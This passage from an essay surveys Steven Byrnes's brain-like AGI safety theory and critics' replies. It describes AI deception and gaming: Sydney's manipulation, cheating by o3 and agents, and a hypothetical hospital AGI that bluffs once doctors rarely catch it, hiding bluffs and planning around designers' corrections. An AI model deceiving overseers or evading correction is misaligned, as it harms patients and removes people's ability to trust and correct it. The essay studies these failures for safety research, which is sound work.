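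The plan would need expensive tools and recordings. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a national laboratory, a non-profit or an ambitious start-up could produce them. They argue that the tools and recordings would help neuroscience and medicine even if they did little for AI, but admit that many of their approaches are still speculative.

Their co-author illustrates the danger of copying human faults with Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which told a journalist it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney had learned from text people wrote on the internet, perhaps including their quarrels. The plan is therefore to copy only the useful parts of human thinking. This is fairly easy for vision, because an experimenter can count mistakes, but harder for the brain's reward signals, because people first have to agree on what counts as a fault.

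### Better eyes and the same goals

The networks in these experiments label pictures and don't plan or pursue anything, so the experiments can't show whether a brain-like system would have acceptable goals. A network that doesn't misidentify objects would also be useful in a robot built for harmful purposes.

Robust vision could still help keep a system to the goals people give it. LeCun's soup robot is safe only if it can tell where the toddler is, and a patterned jumper that kept it from detecting the child would defeat its guardrail. Robustness would also help a network that scores outcomes, such as the one Byrnes imagined for recognising joy, because a planner would have fewer mistakes in the scores to exploit.

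But better vision wouldn't rule out the heroin drip, because the smiles it produces may be real, and a network with perfect human vision would recognise them correctly.

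## Steven Byrnes's model of the brain: where values come from

A person would also recognise those smiles, but would still want to pull out the drips. Steven Byrnes has spent years studying which parts of the brain produce that reaction and whether engineers could build something similar into a machine. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, since revised), a series of 15 essays, he argues that a program could learn the way a brain does and still be indifferent to people.

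Byrnes, a physicist by training, was a research fellow at Astera as of the end of August 2026, according to his profile on the forum LessWrong. Astera also funds Dileep George's attempt to build AGI, but Byrnes does not advocate for that project. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second essay of the series, he wishes everyone would stop trying to work out the details of how the brain learns until there has been much more progress on safety.

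### Learning and steering

Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain, by volume, to the *learning subsystem*, which is mainly the cortex, the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. He thinks these parts *learn from scratch*, meaning that their outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than chance, like those of a neural network with random weights. Genes supply the learning rules, the overall wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns, but whatever these parts know about the world, or about moving the body through it, comes from experience.

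The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. It works from birth, and experience changes it much less. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The steering subsystem also produces the signals that train the learning subsystem, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. In a household robot, the learning subsystem would correspond to the world model and planner, and the steering subsystem to the reward function. Byrnes argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem's training signals.

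That is harder to believe of shame than of hunger. In an essay for Asterisk, the researcher Adam Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. According to Byrnes's theory, the shame Marblestone would feel comes largely from the steering subsystem. But no circuit there represents scientists, and the genes that build the subsystem can't specify which neurons in the cortex will represent them decades later. Byrnes therefore has to explain how a fixed, primitive circuit can respond to a concept the brain learned afterwards.

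### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes's answer is the *thought assessor*, a learned circuit that predicts one particular steering signal. One might predict crying, another goosebumps, and another how rewarding a thought will be overall. He proposes that there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum.

Marblestone uses laughter as an example. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal that a fight is only play. Byrnes suggests that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no other reason to think the animal is in trouble. Tickling a baby meets both conditions, and researchers have found such circuits by tickling rats.

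The laughter assessor starts with connections from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Suppose that one of these neurons fires when the baby's father wiggles his fingers, and another fires when the bedroom lamp is on. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the weights of whichever neurons are firing. After each event, the weights of those neurons change by half the error:

change in weight = ½ × (actual laughter − predicted laughter)

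In each round, the father wiggles his fingers and tickles the baby, who laughs (1). Then he sits quietly, and she doesn't laugh (0). The lamp stays on throughout.

| Rounds | Weight of the fingers | Weight of the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The lamp gains some weight at first because it was on when the baby laughed, but it loses weight whenever it is on and nothing happens. In the end only the fingers predict laughter, and the baby may laugh before they touch her. Her hypothalamus still has no representation of fingers and receives only a forecast that laughter is likely. Real neurons are more complicated, but Byrnes thinks the brain can easily train a single layer of connections roughly this way.

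As the child grows, her cortex forms more abstract concepts, and other assessors learn which of them predict danger or safety. When she is twelve, a friend insults her new haircut in a silly voice. One assessor predicts mild danger because insults often lead to real hurt, while another predicts safety because this friend's insults never do. The combination triggers the same circuit that tickling did, and she laughs, even though her genes specify nothing about haircuts. Shame could come to depend on an admired scientist's opinion in a similar way, perhaps starting with a small child's distress at a parent's angry face.

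### How well the neuroscience supports it

The evidence is strongest for an elaborate steering subsystem. Marblestone cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits while the cortex mostly repeats a general one. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Byrnes adds, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), that researchers have found groups of cells there for parenting and for aggression. He expects the same to be true of people, but the experiments he relies on were in rodents.

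The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is less certain. In 2023 Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eyes, face or limbs, and only gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. That fits the theory, but newborns are hard to study. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Learning is also hard to rule out. Byrnes points out that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and that some learning may happen in the womb.

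He has another argument from the wiring of the cerebellum. It contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in what seem to be locally random combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, but recording even one bit about each granule cell would take

50 billion / 8 ≈ 6 billion bytes

or more than six genomes. Genes could still set the connections by a compact rule, just as a short program can draw an intricate pattern. However, genetically identical fruit flies do have different connections in a similar part of their brains. If the signals are scrambled differently in each animal, whatever receives them has to learn what they mean.

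Neuroscientists rarely discuss the question in these terms, so Byrnes has drawn up his own list of likely opponents. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution gave the mind specialised modules, so they would probably deny that the cortex starts out useless. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would let the cortex produce useful behaviour from the start. Byrnes also criticises Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) for weighing learning against instinct in the brain as a whole, without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in this respect.

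Opponents can point out that the cortex isn't uniform, since one study distinguished 180 areas in it. Byrnes replies that these areas run variations on one learning algorithm. But he also says that his theory is compatible with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in the cortex, and that minor exceptions wouldn't surprise him. Few findings could refute a theory this flexible. He believes it mainly because he keeps finding satisfying explanations of other facts with it, which is weaker support than a risky prediction that came true.

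Thought assessors have the least direct support. The best example comes from songbirds, which learn to sing by comparing their own notes with a memory of an older bird's song. Their dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the remembered one, and these signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Rewards can evidently depend on what an animal has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a simple brain may train many assessors. Neither finding shows that assessors turn tickling into a sense of humour, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

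The argument about safety depends on only one premise from the theory, that brains learn concepts such as "colleague" and "Alzheimer's disease", and Pinker could accept that premise. If evolution did build in simpler concepts, such as a person in pain, engineers might be able to do the same, which would make it easier than Byrnes thinks to give a machine human concerns.

### The empty slot

If Byrnes is right, the source code of a working copy of the learning subsystem will have a slot where programmers can put any reward function they like. If that function always returns zero, the system won't develop a conscience of its own. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board games by reinforcement. If its reward were always zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would never start "fighting for justice".

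The claim about values therefore doesn't follow from brain-like design. Engineers could copy more than 90% of the brain, including nearly everything that makes people clever, and leave out the part that makes people care about one another.

Programmers can also put something sensible in the slot and get an agent that doesn't care. Suppose that a hospital uses a brain-like AGI to recommend treatments. Its designers want it to be useful and honest, so they give it 10 points whenever a doctor approves a recommendation and take away 50 if a doctor later discovers that the recommendation was misleading. One patient's scans are unclear. The AGI can admit that it doesn't know and ask for another week of tests, which doctors approve half the time. Or it can bluff by presenting a guess as a firm diagnosis, which they approve 90% of the time. If d is the probability that they discover the bluff, the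 two answers are worth

honest answer: 10 × 0.5 = 5

bluff: 10 × 0.9 − 50 × d = 9 − 50d

While the AGI is inexperienced, d might be 0.1. The bluff is then worth 4 points, so the AGI gives the honest answer, and its designers see a candid and rather modest system. Later the AGI learns which records doctors check, and d falls to 0.02. The bluff is now worth 8 points, so the AGI bluffs. Its reward function hasn't changed. The AGI was honest only to get approval, and bluffing became a better way to get it once d fell below 0.08.

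Neither calculation takes the patient's survival into account, except that a death might expose the bluff. The AGI is indifferent to the patient, and more medical knowledge wouldn't change that, because knowing how to help someone doesn't make it want to.

The designers could raise the penalty to 500 points, which would lower the threshold for d to 0.008. LeCun is counting on this kind of repeated refinement. Byrnes expects it to work well for a while and then fail badly, because an agent that plans well enough will treat the designers' corrections as another obstacle to plan around. A larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide its bluffs.

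He has the same worry about asking an AGI for help with alignment. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers rewarding it when people like its answers. Experts in the field constantly disagree, so at least some of them must have been convinced by wrong answers. An AGI with this reward would look for a convincing plan, whether or not it was correct.

### Why imitation makes language models cooperative

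Byrnes agrees that language models usually behave well, which may make all this hard for their users to believe. He explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that during its initial training, a language model turns predictions directly into behaviour. If it predicts that the next letter is "a", it outputs "a". By contrast, a person who predicts a rival's next insult doesn't automatically say it.

When people are kind in writing, they usually aren't preparing to betray the reader. A model that imitates them therefore picks up mostly sincere kindness, along with some bad temper and nonsense. Developers then use human ratings to select kind answers. This removes much of the bad temper, but raters can't tell sincere kindness from treacherous kindness because the two look the same. In a later stage, reinforcement learning rewards models for getting the right result on tasks such as mathematics and programming.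 Byrnes thinks this stage favours ruthlessness, and the cheating by o3 and the Hugging Face agents fits his view.

He claims that imitation still accounts for about 99% of what language models can do. In an invented example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after the final stage. One way to compare the stages is to count how many times each doubles the chance:

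imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 doublings

everything after: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 doublings

That makes imitation's share 95%, so even by his own figures 99% is a little high. A reader raises a more serious objection in the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, an essay Byrnes published in July 2026. The reader thinks the amount learned is the wrong thing to measure, because imitation may teach a model which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a few bits from reinforcement learning may change its goals. Byrnes replies that imitation shapes goals too. A model that completes "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something close to a goal, which becomes a real goal when the model can use tools. But he accepts that he can't work out from first principles how quickly reinforcement learning will wear away the kindness.

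A brain-like AGI wouldn't have this kindness to begin with, because it wouldn't learn by this kind of imitation. People copy one another because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person she admires does it, or avoid it because a person she despises does. In Byrnes's example, an agent with no social drives watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The agent would learn that people who stand there get ice cream, which would matter to it only if it already wanted some. Knowing Ahmed's hopes and feelings wouldn't make it care about them, just as soldiers can predict what their enemies are thinking without caring about them.

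*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful view. People constantly simulate what others want, and it often feels good to do what someone else would like, even a stranger. Simulating people may come with a weak drive to satisfy them, in which case an AI that understood us better would also treat us better. Byrnes would reply that the good feeling comes from the steering subsystem, which a machine might lack.

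### Psychopathy and ordinary cruelty

Psychopaths provide some evidence that simulating people doesn't always lead to kindness. Some are very good at working out what other people feel, and use that skill to manipulate them. According to Byrnes, psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others have accidentally taught them to fake empathy better. Some psychopaths are also highly competent, so an AGI without normal social drives might do its work very well, and its designers couldn't tell from the good results that anything was missing.

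David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly were more optimistic in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argued that if an AGI works like a brain, it makes sense to reason about it as we do about people. They also suggested that such an AGI might need basic social drives to develop human abilities. If so, designers who wanted a capable system would have to include the drives that could make it friendly. Psychopathy is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because psychopaths grow up among other people and may still enjoy company or status.

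Herd has since changed his mind. He now thinks that a brain-like AGI probably won't have our social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He also says that having them might not be enough, since people behave well partly because of the society they live in, and an AGI wouldn't be in the same position. *Alignment is social* similarly describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act well towards others.

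Herd also points out that psychopathy alone can't explain genocide and slavery, because many of the people who took part had ordinary social instincts. Some persuaded themselves that the victims had started the conflict or weren't human, and others went along because they feared for their families. So even a perfect copy of a normal person's drives wouldn't be safe in every setting.

### Which drives to copy

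Byrnes doesn't want to copy all of them. He thinks that four rewards explain much of human social life:

| | How they feel | How they feel about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | *Sympathy*: their happiness is rewarding | *Approval*: their good opinion is rewarding |
| Enemies | *Schadenfreude*: their suffering is rewarding | *Provocation*: their anger is rewarding |

He would leave out both rewards for enemies, which would remove one source of cruelty but not indifference. Sympathy applies only to those who count as people, or near enough. Human brains seem to decide this partly with innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, and partly by learning from friends and heroes. An AGI might learn to ignore some people, or devote a lot of resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy can even make indifference more likely, because thinking about someone's suffering is unpleasant,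 which gives us a reason to decide that the sufferer doesn't count.

Sympathy alone would also lead an AGI back to the drips. Approval is supposed to prevent this. In people, it develops into pride in qualities such as honesty and respect for other people's wishes. Suppose the hospital's AGI lost 5 points in pride whenever it knew it was bluffing. A bluff would then be worth at most 4, however small d became, and the AGI would keep giving the honest answer.

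Byrnes isn't sure that pride would last in an AGI far more powerful than the people around it. His pessimistic argument is that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody catching him, and an AGI that nobody could catch might have no such thought. His optimistic argument is that annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident that he is right, so he must care about being honest and correct, not just about what others think. He concludes that this kind of pride can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only in the right sort of design.

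Byrnes tentatively suggests an AGI that hates being confused and comes to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him. Nobody has written code for the mechanism, which Byrnes defends but also calls crazy and convoluted. In the hospital example, the mechanism would have to detect when the AGI knows it is bluffing, and the AGI's concept of a bluff would be somewhere in its learned world model.

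### Four objections to relying on interpretability

If people could read that world model, they could find the idea and attach a penalty to it. Byrnes has four objections to relying on this. Some of what the AGI knows may never make sense to anyone, such as the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if people can understand any one entry with enough care, there will be millions of them. The AGI will also keep learning, so what it knows and wants may change after the inspection. And a company that keeps stopping its AGI to inspect it may lose to a careless rival that runs 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

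Some people reply that a brain-like world model would at least be easier to understand than a language model's. Byrnes calls this a "red herring", because people would have to deal with all four problems either way.

He is right that a system can be easier to read than a language model and still not be readable enough to rely on. But most of his objections are matters of degree. Suppose an AGI forms 10,000 new entries a day and inspectors can check 1,000. They fall further behind every day, but if the design were ten times easier to read, they could keep up. A company choosing between two designs should care about that difference, even if inspection alone wouldn't make either one safe.

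Byrnes would use interpretability as one part of a plan. His proposal needs labels on the AGI's concepts of human emotions so that the reward function can refer to them. In July 2026 he leaned towards letting the AGI form these concepts by watching videos of people, and then having programmers find and label them. The programmers would have to find only a few concepts instead of reading millions of entries. But he says this approach has an unsolved problem with updating, the same one he found in LeCun's fixed cost function.

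### Studying the brain's teacher

Marblestone thinks that neuroscientists should look for the answer in the steering subsystem. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which training signals to use, and the brain may use a great many. Researchers could compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts to try to find out which signals an animal needs to become friendly.

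Byrnes acknowledges that the idea would need huge brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years, and that the results might not apply to an AI much more intelligent than people. He also accepts that if large language models are enough for AGI, as many researchers believe, we can't learn much about AI safety from his model.

Marblestone thinks that this research could help develop a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton has become more optimistic about alignment because mammals have a maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. This is a good answer to the pessimistic side of Byrnes's view, because a mother's care doesn't depend on her baby being able to catch her misbehaving. Researchers can also study this instinct in the hypothalamus of rodents.

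But a mother cares mainly for her own young, and an AGI would have to regard all of us as its children. A baby also gets its way mostly by crying, so an AGI with a crude version of the instinct might just look for the easiest way to stop the crying. Even a devoted mother constantly overrules her baby, which is good for the baby, but most adults wouldn't want an AGI to overrule their everyday choices.

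The order of discoveries matters too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that attempts to copy whole brains might first produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person. He thought such an AI could be more dangerous than either a complete copy, which would at least have a known person's motives, or an AI built on principles its engineers understood.

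In Byrnes's theory, this could happen if researchers worked out how the cortex learns before they understood the hypothalamus, and then had to make up a reward function. Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm may be fairly simple, and doesn't rule out someone finding it within five years. Astera's published research questions are mostly about learning and planning, so Bostrom's warning applies to its programme as well.

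### How human-like does a safe motive have to be?

Byrnes looks to human drives because they are the only known example of what he wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI has to be so much like us. Shortly before he joined Anthropic, he wrote a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough.

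Carlsmith accepts that the drives may be strange, and that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can would leave a world with almost nothing of value to us. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, without giving them grand goals of their own. In his view, the most important thing is for such an AI to reliably turn down chances to deceive people, to resist being shut down or to seize power, even if its reasons aren't human ones. He compares this with image classifiers, which may be reliable enough for real use despite adversarial examples. By this standard, the hospital's AGI needn't feel anything for its patients as long as it always refuses to bluff.

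Refusing to bluff is much like the pride that Byrnes wants, since both apply to the act itself and not to its results. Carlsmith admits that an AI that also has long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that doesn't technically break its rules, and that the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than us to turn down power for alien reasons, and that if we have to do it at all, we should stop as soon as possible.

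His main reason for hope is that developers have found it fairly easy to get decent behaviour from AI, even in situations somewhat unlike those in training. He thinks it helps that the models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, from an enormous amount of human writing. If Byrnes is right about imitation, this success is weak evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave, because such an AGI could learn the same concepts without learning to act on them.
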